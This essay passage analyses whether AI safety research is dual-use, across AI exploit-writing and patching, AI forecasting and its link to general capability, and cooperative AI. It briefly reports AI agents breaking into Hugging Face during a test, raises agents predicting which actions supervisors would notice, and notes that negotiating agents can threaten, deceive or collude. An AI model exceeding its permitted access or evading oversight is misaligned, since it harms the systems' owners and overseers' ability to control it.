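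Four teams published their systems as open-source software on the day of the results, and DARPA said the other three would follow within weeks. Anyone can therefore use the parts that search for flaws and ignore the parts that repair them. Releasing these systems clearly goes beyond releasing detectors. But the scoring discouraged gain-of-function work about as much as a contest in finding flaws can. A patch earned three times as many points as a proof of a flaw, and the proof only had to trigger a fault, which is far short of taking over a computer.

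The published systems' usefulness to attackers depends largely on the language model behind them. Each system is a scaffold, software that gives a model tools and a procedure without changing the model itself. Whoever runs the scaffold can make it more useful later by connecting a stronger model. The 2025 results are therefore a poor guide to the effect of the release in later years.

### Where the attacking skill comes from

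The 2024 study *Safetywashing* tested chat models on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help people build weapons or attack computers. More capable models tended to answer more of the hacking questions correctly. Each correct answer lowers a model's safety score, so the correlation between capabilities and safety scores was −86.0%.

If A is a model's accuracy on the questions, its safety score S rises as A falls, so the ranking by S is the ranking by A in reverse. Reversing a ranking flips the sign of the correlation and leaves its size alone:

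ρ(capability, S) = −ρ(capability, A)

Among the models of that time, the correlation between general capability and hacking knowledge was therefore +86.0%. A company could call the same questions a test of defensive knowledge and report a higher score with each more capable model. *Safetywashing* concludes that weaponization benchmarks are not prone to safetywashing, but that holds only as long as a high score means the model lacks the knowledge.

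The 2026 evidence more directly shows models' skill at attacking, as distinct from their knowledge. Carlini, a co-author of the 2021 paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, was also the first author of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview. His team had models write exploits for Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. A month before, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, an advantage for defenders that lasted one generation of models.

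Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities. They attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model much better at patching. This explanation is plausible because ordinary programming involves a lot of looking for mistakes, and an agent that can test an idea, read the error message and try again can do this when writing an exploit as well as when building a web page. The WMDP correlation also supports this explanation.

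The statement is Anthropic's own account of a single model, and the word "explicitly" means that some of the coding tasks may have involved security problems. A newsletter article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, reported the statement as the stronger claim that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks at all.

Outside tests confirm that the skill is real, whatever its origin. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI agents can find and carry out long attacks by themselves on two simulated networks, and one of the attacks takes 32 steps. AISI says that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulations, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the second, which every other model had failed. AISI had told the model to attack and given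 it network access. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* notes that the model cannot reliably carry out such attacks on well-protected networks without human help.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Only one of the benchmarks explicitly tests defense, by having models write rules that detect attacks. The index therefore mainly measures exploit-writing and is weak evidence of how well models defend systems.

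The evidence that Mythos Preview was a similar advance at finding flaws is weaker. Twenty-one organizations, including users of the model, disclosed 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 than in their 2025 baseline. But they had also begun to spend much more on searching, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase was due to the model. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, whose maintainers had already checked the code with other AI tools. The startup AISLE claims that even small models with downloadable weights can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this claim alone doesn't show that the small models are as good as Mythos Preview. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denies that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other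 models.

If the hacking skill of leading models comes mostly from general progress, a defensive project that applies an existing model adds little to that skill. Most of the project's potential harm would come from what it publishes, such as scaffolds, exploits and tests. Anthropic supported two academic benchmarks of exploit-writing, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. They are useful for diagnosis, but an automatically scored test can also serve as a training target, and ExploitGym contains 898 real vulnerabilities. The old warning about gain-of-function work applies more strongly to these benchmarks than to anything in DARPA's contest.

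### Giving defenders a head start

Governments and companies might accept that the skills are dual-use and try to control who gets them first. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a system two years before Mythos Preview. A developer that discovered a dangerous ability in its model would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass the report to agencies and companies that could prepare a defense before the public learned of the ability. In one hypothetical case, a developer finds that an unreleased model is good at cyberattacks, and the government helps it use that ability to protect critical infrastructure.

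Anthropic voluntarily did something similar. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but did not release it to the general public. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that one of the main reasons for this restriction was the model's ability to build complete attacks, which concerned Anthropic more than its ability to find flaws. This fits Epoch's interpretation of the evidence, that the model was furthest ahead in writing exploits.

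It also somewhat weakens the case for the arrangement. Defenders mainly need to find and fix flaws, and they could already do much of that with publicly available models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that customers used one such model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The chosen partners gained better confirmation, fewer false alarms and a better idea of which flaws were serious. These save a good deal of expert time, but they are a smaller advantage than being the only ones with a model that can find flaws.

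In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is above "High" in the company's risk framework. It still began releasing the model that month. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, a small group of testers has the full capabilities, and the company plans to widen access to less restricted versions. Anthropic had instead limited who could use its model at all. OpenAI's approach lets many more people benefit from Astra's other abilities, but it fails if users find a way round the refusals. In May, Anthropic had said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models of this class.

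Neither approach protects against what a model does while its developer is using it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

Anthropic had already let verified security professionals use its public models without some of the usual safeguards, and in October 2026 it expanded that access for vetted teams, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). A broader program reaches more of the defenders who need it, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse an account or lose control of it. A company therefore cannot keep widening access and still expect restricted access to hold attackers back.

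### The patching race

Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They have their own source code and can scan it for flaws before releasing a program, when attackers can't yet exploit them. A fix also protects every user who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each target separately. Carlini and colleagues expect these advantages to prevail in the long run. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. When fuzzers became widely used, people worried that they would help attackers. Attackers did use them, but today fuzzers do a great deal to protect open-source software.

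The analogy is helpful but incomplete, because a fuzzer only reports a crash and a skilled person must still do the difficult work of building an exploit. Mythos Preview can do that work too. Anthropic engineers without security training asked it for exploits in the evening and had working ones the next morning. The shortage of skilled people limited attackers more than it limited large software companies, which could hire them, so a tool that replaces those people may not favor defenders the way fuzzers did. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers may gain in the short term if developers release such models carelessly.

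Scanning first also helps only if attackers would have found the same flaws. The evidence suggests that they often would. The developers of OpenSSH, the remote login software, have several times seen a researcher independently find a security flaw that an AI tool had already found. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers now publish fixes more often instead of saving them up. When searches overlap like this, each repair probably removes a flaw that an attacker would have found. An unrepaired flaw is also more dangerous, even if the only person who knows about it is honest, because an attacker may find it too.

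The greatest difficulty for defenders is that a patch is public. Anyone can compare the old version of a program with the new one and look for the mistake that the developers corrected. Users who have not yet updated are then exposed for a period of

days exposed = day the user installs the patch − day attackers have a working exploit

if this is positive, and otherwise not at all. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a user installs a patch 30 days after its release. If attackers need 25 days to turn the patch into an exploit, the user is exposed for 5 days. If an AI model does it in one day, the exposure is 29 days, although neither the patch nor the user has become any slower.

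Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) says that in November 2026 Google's threat researchers reported at least one criminal or hostile operation that can turn a newly released patch into a working attack without a human. Software companies have long waited around 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of a flaw, to give users time to update. This wait protects users much less when a machine can work out the details from the patch itself.

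Sometimes the details leak even earlier. The security firm Calif had to disclose a flaw in the programming language PHP in October 2026 and one in Java in November, both ahead of schedule, because word of each had got out. The makers of Java published fixes the same afternoon, but installing them was much slower. Hackaday explains that administrators had to replace Java everywhere they had installed it, including inside packaged applications where standard scanning tools would not detect the flaw.

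Defenders can respond by installing patches faster. When attackers began to exploit a flaw in some installations of OpenSSH in November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished testing them. This shortens the time that systems are exposed but raises the chance that a faulty patch will break something or introduce a new flaw. The finalists in DARPA's contest took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and checking machine-written patches is likely to take longer than writing them.

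The volume of patches makes it harder to install them quickly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, compared with about 100 a month the year before. Hackaday reports that the company credits language models for the increase. Each fix protects the customers who install it, but it also gives attackers a hint about a vulnerability in systems that haven't been patched.

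Attackers exploit very few known flaws. Researchers and companies had registered roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, while CISA's list of those known to be under attack had grown by only around 200, equal to 0.2% of that total. Defenders can prevent many attacks by dealing with these first. But the proportion could rise, because attackers may have left most flaws alone when exploits took scarce skill to write, and AI is removing that obstacle. The list also misses attacks that nobody has noticed. For example, a suspected Chinese espionage group used a flaw in VMware's server-management software for more than two months before the company released a fix.

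### How long restricted access helps

A head start is worthwhile only if defenders can use the time. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within six weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

Fixes to open-source software came much more slowly. Anthropic itself scanned over 1,000 projects, and by late May its model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Human experts checked many of these before Anthropic reported them, but some maintainers asked to receive reports directly, and Anthropic sent out 1,129 unchecked ones. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that by 22 May the company had told maintainers about 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic said that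 many reports were recent and that it was probably missing some fixes, but it conceded that the bottleneck in security was now how fast people could check and repair flaws, rather than finding them.

The gap between findings and fixes widened over time. Anthropic's public ledger gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in two months, according to counts by the security company VulnCheck. Its analyst Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 37,966 findings and 217 fixes by 9 November. About 1,650 of those findings were duplicates, nearly eight times the number fixed.

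The number of fixes is uncertain. In September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, more than double what Garrity found in the ledger, and the discrepancy supports Schneier's complaint that outsiders have to take too much on trust. Even 421 would have been under 2% of the findings. The ledger also leaves out most of what partners repaired in their own products, so it understates how much the project fixed. In October Anthropic said that at least 129,000 flaws had been verified across the whole project.

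Many of the unrepaired flaws may not matter much. Among flaws in the ledger that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers rated for severity, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. In April, by contrast, experts hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. The maintainers know better whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in practice, but they have some reason to play down mistakes in their own work. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 registered vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

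Restricted access therefore seems to have helped most where the recipient wrote the software, employed engineers and could send updates directly to users. It helped volunteer projects much less, although a great many commercial products depend on them. These projects lack people to check reports and write fixes, so a longer head start with a better tool for finding flaws adds to their backlog. Help with checking and fixing would have been more useful to them, and it is also less useful to attackers.

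The head start lasts until others catch up, and Epoch's estimate gives a rough idea of when that might be. If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend in April 2026 and the trend continues, a typical leading model would match it in about November, with a 90% interval of July 2026 to May 2027. A single strong release could end the lead sooner. The Decoder thought in April that comparable models were probably not far behind, and Anthropic itself expected many companies to have them soon.

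Those would mostly be commercial models, whose owners can still refuse requests and close accounts. Restrictions lose nearly all their effect once a model of similar skill has open weights, because anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it privately. The relevant delay is therefore the time leading models take to catch up plus the time open-weight models lag behind them. If that lag were six months, a figure chosen only for illustration, the central estimate would move from November 2026 to about May 2027. A lag measured on general benchmarks could mislead here, because Mythos Preview was much further ahead in some cyber skills than in others.

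The lag may already be short for finding flaws. If AISLE is right about small open-weight models, attackers can already use them to search for many vulnerabilities, and no company can withdraw that ability. Keeping the strongest models from the public can delay the spread of exploit-writing for longer, perhaps by a year on the figures above. But writing an exploit is easiest when the attacker starts from a published patch, which shows where the flaw was, and at least one group had automated this seven months after Anthropic's restricted release.

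## Is better AI forecasting anything more than better general AI?

Forecasting here means giving probabilities for future events, such as a 30% chance that a government falls within a year. It takes knowledge, research and judgment, and language models have gained in all three as they became more capable. On the questions researchers use for comparison, the best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people. The main difficulty with cyberdefense was that attackers can use a defender's skills, but with forecasting it is unclear whether there is a separate skill to work on. If models forecast better only because they are more capable in general, a forecasting project adds little unless it raises general capability, which its proposers wanted to avoid.

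### The 2022 case

Hendrycks and his co-author based their case on crises, when leaders have little foresight or time and act on gut feeling. They thought humanity had come closest to global catastrophe in such situations, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis. They argued that forecasting and advisory systems might make rash decisions rarer, partly by pointing out contradictions in a leader's thinking. They also saw a use for forecasting in AI policy. A developer may deploy a system hastily because it overestimates its rivals' progress, and a good forecast could correct that mistake.

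They made this case cautiously. They called the area tentative, rated its importance two out of three, and wrote that it would not solve any fundamental problem in AI safety on its own. They wanted the field to discourage the work if it seemed to improve general capabilities such as reasoning or research.

They did offer one reassurance, though they gave no figures for it. In people, they wrote, forecasting ability and IQ are not strongly related, and even smart people find exceptional forecasting hard to learn. Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule of thumb treats a skill as general if education or general cognitive ability strongly predicts it, so forecasting would count as specialized. But the inference from people to models is weak, because people who enter forecasting tournaments probably differ from one another in general ability much less than a 2023 language model differs from a 2026 one.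 Among people of similar general ability, other traits decide who forecasts well, such as patience or a willingness to change one's mind, but general ability may explain nearly all the difference between models that vary so widely in it.

The same post lists the objection that "the essence of intelligence is prediction", which would make forecasting research hard to separate from research on intelligence. Language models seem to offer some support for this, but only for one kind of prediction: developers produce general ability largely by training them to predict the next piece of text across an enormous, varied collection. A program that predicts elections by averaging polls also makes predictions, but nobody expects it to write better code. The objection is therefore too broad to establish what a particular forecasting project will do.

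### What a Brier score rewards

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question this is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better.

The average combines two different qualities. Take all the events to which a forecaster gave the probability f, and suppose that a share p of them happened. The average score for this group is

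p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (f − p)² is the calibration error. It is zero if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The refinement term, p(1 − p), is small when the forecaster has sorted events into those that almost always happen and those that almost never do, which takes knowledge.

Suppose half of all events happen. Forecaster A knows only this and always says 50%. Forecaster B can tell likely events from unlikely ones but is overconfident, saying 90% for a group in which 80% happen and 10% for an equally large group in which 20% happen. Forecaster C sorts the events into the same groups but says 80% and 20%.

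| Forecaster | Calibration error term | Refinement term | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B: 90% or 10% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| C: 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

B is far more useful than A, even though it is worse calibrated. B's score is 0.08 better than A's, and correcting B's overconfidence would improve its score by only another 0.01.

*Safetywashing* measured these qualities in language models, using exam questions. Among chat models, accuracy on MMLU had a correlation of 95.5% with Brier scores but only 20.1% with calibration error. For image classifiers tested on ImageNet, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. The paper concluded that the Brier score is a reasonable way to compare calibration methods on a single model, because the model's knowledge stays the same. Across different models, the score mostly reflects accuracy and is highly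 misleading as a measure of calibration.

Forecasting leaderboards also rank models by Brier score, so a better score may reflect greater knowledge and doesn't establish that a model has become better at judging its own uncertainty. But the 95.5% figure does not carry over to forecasting. A sufficiently knowledgeable model can know the answer to an MMLU question with certainty, which reduces the refinement term to zero. Nobody can know in January how an election in November will turn out, so for real events part of that term remains however capable the forecaster is. Event forecasting also requires finding recent information and judging how much it matters, which MMLU does not test.

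*Safetywashing* recommends calibration error for measuring calibration, but forecasting researchers cannot avoid the problem by reporting only that. Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, yet its forecasts would be useless to a president. The purpose of forecasting research is accuracy, so its results will depend to some extent on general knowledge.

### Forecasting scores and general capability

The best direct evidence comes from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute maintains. Every two weeks, a program releases new questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. "Market questions" come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from forecasting websites. "Dataset questions" come from applying templates to regularly updated data, such as whether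 the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

In 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) answered questions from a set of 200. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 and the public's scored 0.121. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of 17 language models, scored 0.122.

Karger and colleagues then compared the models' Brier scores with two general measures. The correlation was −0.68 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and −0.67 with the logarithm of training computation. Both are negative because a lower Brier score is better. These are ordinary correlations with single measures, so they can't be compared directly with the capabilities correlations in *Safetywashing*.

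The results are imprecise, but they support the view that generally stronger models forecast better. For 17 models, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval around the first correlation, −0.68, at roughly −0.9 to −0.3. The second correlation has a p-value of 0.046, so it is barely significant at the usual 5% level. Even if −0.68 is exactly right, Arena ratings account for slightly less than half of the variance in forecasting scores.

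Forecasts have since improved steadily. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) adjusted scores for question difficulty, because newer models had answered different questions. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. The best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. At that rate, they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval of December 2025 to January 2028. The post also calls forecasting a "valuable proxy for general intelligence", which supports using ForecastBench to test models but suggests that forecasting is not a specialized skill.

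Some of GPT-4.5's success came from copying market prices. Models on the main leaderboard can see the market price for each market question, which is in effect a crowd's forecast. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Models on the main leaderboard improved by 0.015 points a year on market questions, while models that did not see prices improved by 0.036. So copying hides differences between models, since a weak model and a strong one get the same score if both repeat the price. For the same reason, the correlation between such scores and general capability may well understate how closely the two are related.

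### The dispute over parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for a difference was 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for the others, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy but do not show that accuracy is equal. Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on market questions, a first for any AI. The institute said the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

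Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The AI systems have since answered entirely different questions, so the two sets of forecasts can be compared only through a statistical adjustment. The institute agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' services.

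Its complaint that the superforecasters worked "largely alone" is less convincing. Karger and colleagues report that the superforecasters could see and discuss each other's forecasts during roughly the second half of a nine-day exercise. But they could not update their forecasts over weeks or months, as they do for clients.

Luck is another possible explanation, because so many AI systems take part. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who expected that, with enough entries, one would eventually pass the human score by chance. Something like this happened in March 2026, when four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard of dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that three had dropped below by April. By July, however, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters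 on that leaderboard. Luck in individual entries is unlikely to explain so many, although an error in the human baseline would affect all of them.

Good Judgment also complained that nobody had examined whether the leading systems were just repeating market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested this a month later using 423,396 forecasts on market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 were reliably less accurate than the market price, and none was reliably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly unfair to the entries, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price the forecasters had seen. Still, three quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

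Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest to reliably beating the price, with leads of 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points. Dominus argues that both leads deserve a test without the correction, because others had singled out these two entries beforehand. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi, which the institute had named because it did so well on the same leaderboard. Copying the prices cannot explain Cassi's lead if that lead is real.

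Copying the market price explains much of what simpler systems achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute converts Brier scores to a scale on which always saying 50% scores 50 points and perfect foresight scores 100. On market questions, its basic model runs scored 51.5 when they weren't given the price and 68.1 when they were. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline. In each of its comparisons, a team of its Pro Forecasters, who have excellent records, answers the same new questions as the AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score per question of the best bots against the Pros, where a negative number means that the Pros did better:

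| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

These results are better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench, because both sides answered the same questions at the same time. The bots fell further behind in early 2025 even though language models were improving, so the choice of questions and the strength of the Pros' team probably affect the gap a good deal. Only the best bots, combined as a team, came close to parity. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points in the summer, and four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot.

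Human baselines in such comparisons are also changing, because many leading forecasters now use AI for research. In a new contest, people with AI tools compete against AI alone. The 2024 baseline comes closer to measuring how well people forecast without AI, which is one reason to keep it.

### What forecasting-specific work adds

Most AI forecasters consist of a general language model inside a scaffold that guides its research, runs it several times and combines the answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post, cites a Metaculus estimate that a good scaffold improves forecasts as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

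This allows a rough estimate of how much of the total improvement comes from forecasting-specific work. At 0.016 Brier points a year, nine months of progress is worth 0.012 points. The distance from GPT-4's score to the superforecasters' is 0.131 − 0.081 = 0.050 points. The scaffold's share of that distance is

0.012 / 0.050 = 24%

so general progress would account for about three quarters of it. The calculation applies an estimate from Metaculus to scores from ForecastBench, so it gives only an order of magnitude. Some people in the field told Astral Codex Ten that nine months was too low. But in November Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put general models only about six months behind specialized forecasters, which would reduce the share to 16%.

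Metaculus's own projections are consistent with a lead of this size. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that the plain models it tests with a standard prompt would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. The best scaffolded bots had nearly matched the Pros about a year before that date.

Even the scaffold's share is not entirely due to better forecasting methods. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes two systems that were tied early in 2026. Cassi's used a long pipeline that broke questions into parts, searched for news and combined several models. xAI's gave a newer model ordinary search and coding tools and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi's pipeline also reconsidered any forecast far from the market price, which improved its score by nearly 0.01 points. That gain equals about seven months of general progress, and it comes largely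 from using what human bettors already know.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose writer works with the forecasting startup Preseen, also credits general progress. In 2025 he doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind as the models learned to reason better, and he now considers their speed in research their main advantage. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. Reading foreign documents quickly helps with forecasting, but it is a general capability.

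The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* attributes much of the improvement to the large companies that scale up language models. It also reports that a bot one man built in under 150 hours won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, ahead of several funded startups. A single tournament involves a lot of luck, but the result suggests that a good scaffold doesn't require much specialized research.

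All this evidence concerns how general AI progress affects forecasting. Forecasting scaffolds probably have little effect on general capabilities, because they leave the model unchanged, although their search and aggregation methods can be useful for other research tasks. Training a model on forecasting questions could have wider effects because it changes the model.

The close link between forecasting scores and general capability may not last. The same Astral Codex Ten post from July quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They reason that such events are partly random and that human forecasters are already near the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go well beyond the best people. If Kapoor and Narayanan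 are right, forecasting scores will level off while models become more capable in other ways. The correlation would then weaken, but only because these questions left little room for improvement.

### The questions leaders would ask

So far, work on AI forecasting seems to provide a modest lead over general AI progress alone. It could add more on questions that benchmarks test poorly, including many that a leader would ask in a crisis.

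Rare disasters are one example. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening and a forecaster says 0%. By the formula above, the expected penalty is (0 − 0.01)² = 0.0001 Brier points, less than a hundredth of one year's progress on ForecastBench. Yet a leader who believes an accidental nuclear launch is impossible may act very differently from one who believes the chance is 1 in 100. Hendrycks and his co-author listed a related criticism, that a benchmark would need decades of historical data to test forecasts of extreme events. They also cited Nassim Taleb's argument that relying on forecasts gives people a false sense of security about such events. A high average score could add to that false sense of security if leaders took it as proof that the system forecasts disasters reliably.

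Leaders also need conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how likely an outcome is if they take a particular action. Astral Codex Ten reported in November that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested such questions about a year earlier and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts it consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. Models in the 2024 ForecastBench round were similarly weak at judging how likely two events were to happen together.

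Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. If presidents order naval blockades mainly when war is already likely, the probability of war given a blockade will be high even if blockades reduce the danger. A president needs to know how a blockade would change the probability of war, but no one can rerun a past crisis with a different decision. The institute is therefore experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on. Success in a game may not carry over to real politics, but the method can at least test whether a model distinguishes cause from correlation.

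Forecasts of AI progress are the most directly relevant to AI safety, and forecasters have a poor record on them. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Surprises about AI tend to be correlated, so these failures may amount to a single large mistake. But they concern the area where Hendrycks and his co-author hoped forecasts would prevent hasty deployment.

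Finally, leaders have to believe the forecast. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters how likely a US–China treaty to slow AI development was. He hoped for such a treaty, but they gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%, and he decided the question was outside their competence. He may be right, but a leader can dismiss any unwelcome forecast the same way.

### Who else gains from better forecasts

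Traders are already using AI forecasts. The Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a cofounder of Preseen as saying that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers. Another cofounder turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Most of these profits come from less informed bettors, which may be unfair but poses little threat to civilization. AI trading could also make market prices more accurate, which helps everyone who relies on them. But as AI systems place more of the bets, forecasters who copy the market price will increasingly be copying other AI systems, and an error that these systems share could go unnoticed.

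Because AI forecasts cost so little, many more people can get these benefits. The Hindustan Times reports that a prediction from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one from the startup FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Astral Codex Ten expects political campaigns to ask how an advertisement would affect their chances. Such a forecast would help a manipulative campaign as much as any other, because it doesn't depend on whether the advertisement is honest.

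There is less evidence about military use. The forecasting startup Mantic has worked for the British government, and Astral Codex Ten predicts that defense analysts will use AI forecasts to argue for new weapons. A government may hold back if it learns that an attack would probably fail, but go ahead if it learns that its victim's allies would probably not intervene. Good forecasts make miscalculation less likely when both sides have them, but if only one side does, it can better choose when to attack. Preseen's other cofounder told the newspaper that he worries Russia or China may have better systems.

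An AI agent that plans its own actions needs forecasts too. In the simplest textbook model, an agent considers each possible action a and chooses the one with the highest value of

Σ P(outcome | a) × value(outcome)

summed over the possible outcomes. P(outcome | a) is the probability that the outcome will follow if the agent takes the action, which is exactly what a president needs to know about a blockade. Research that succeeds in improving such forecasts would therefore supply a main component of planning. The general and dual-use spillovers of forecasting research are likely to be largest here, on the questions where it could also do the most for leaders.

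Hendrycks and his co-author saw this problem in another of their research areas, teaching AI to make moral decisions. They advised researchers to use a model's existing ability to predict consequences, because building better predictive models would advance general capabilities. The same reasoning applies to AI that predicts the consequences of a leader's choices, and is a reason to build scaffolds for existing models rather than train new ones.

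Better forecasts could also help people supervise AI agents. *Safetywashing* mentions the argument, without endorsing it, that forecasting systems could become superhuman at predicting what other AI systems will do, because they can learn from events and don't need human judges. An agent with the same skill could predict which of its actions its supervisors would notice. Scores on election or inflation questions do not show whether supervisors or agents would gain more.

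## Does teaching AI to negotiate also teach it to coerce, deceive and collude?

One of a negotiator's main skills is predicting how others will respond to their actions. Researchers in cooperative AI want to use such skills to help people and AI systems reach agreements that benefit everyone involved. The same skills can help an agent threaten, mislead or exclude others, as the field's founders acknowledged from the start. But in recent tests, models with fairly similar strategic skill cooperated at very different rates, so it may be possible to change a model's willingness to cooperate without making it a better strategist.

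### Four abilities and their other uses

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed cooperative AI, in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, as a field of research to help people and machines improve their joint welfare. They named four abilities cooperation requires: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. One of their examples is a car that has to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver will make room only if the car moves on instead of staying in the gap. The car has to work out what the other driver wants, signal its intention and make its promise to move on believable. Institutions such as congestion charges can reduce the number of these encounters.

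Each ability has a harmful use. An agent that understands what others want can also find their weaknesses more easily. To communicate with someone whose interests partly differ from its own, an agent must send believable messages and tell honest replies from false ones, and a liar needs both skills too. Commitments make both promises and threats believable. Reputation systems, a common kind of institution, let strangers trade safely, including criminals on the dark web.

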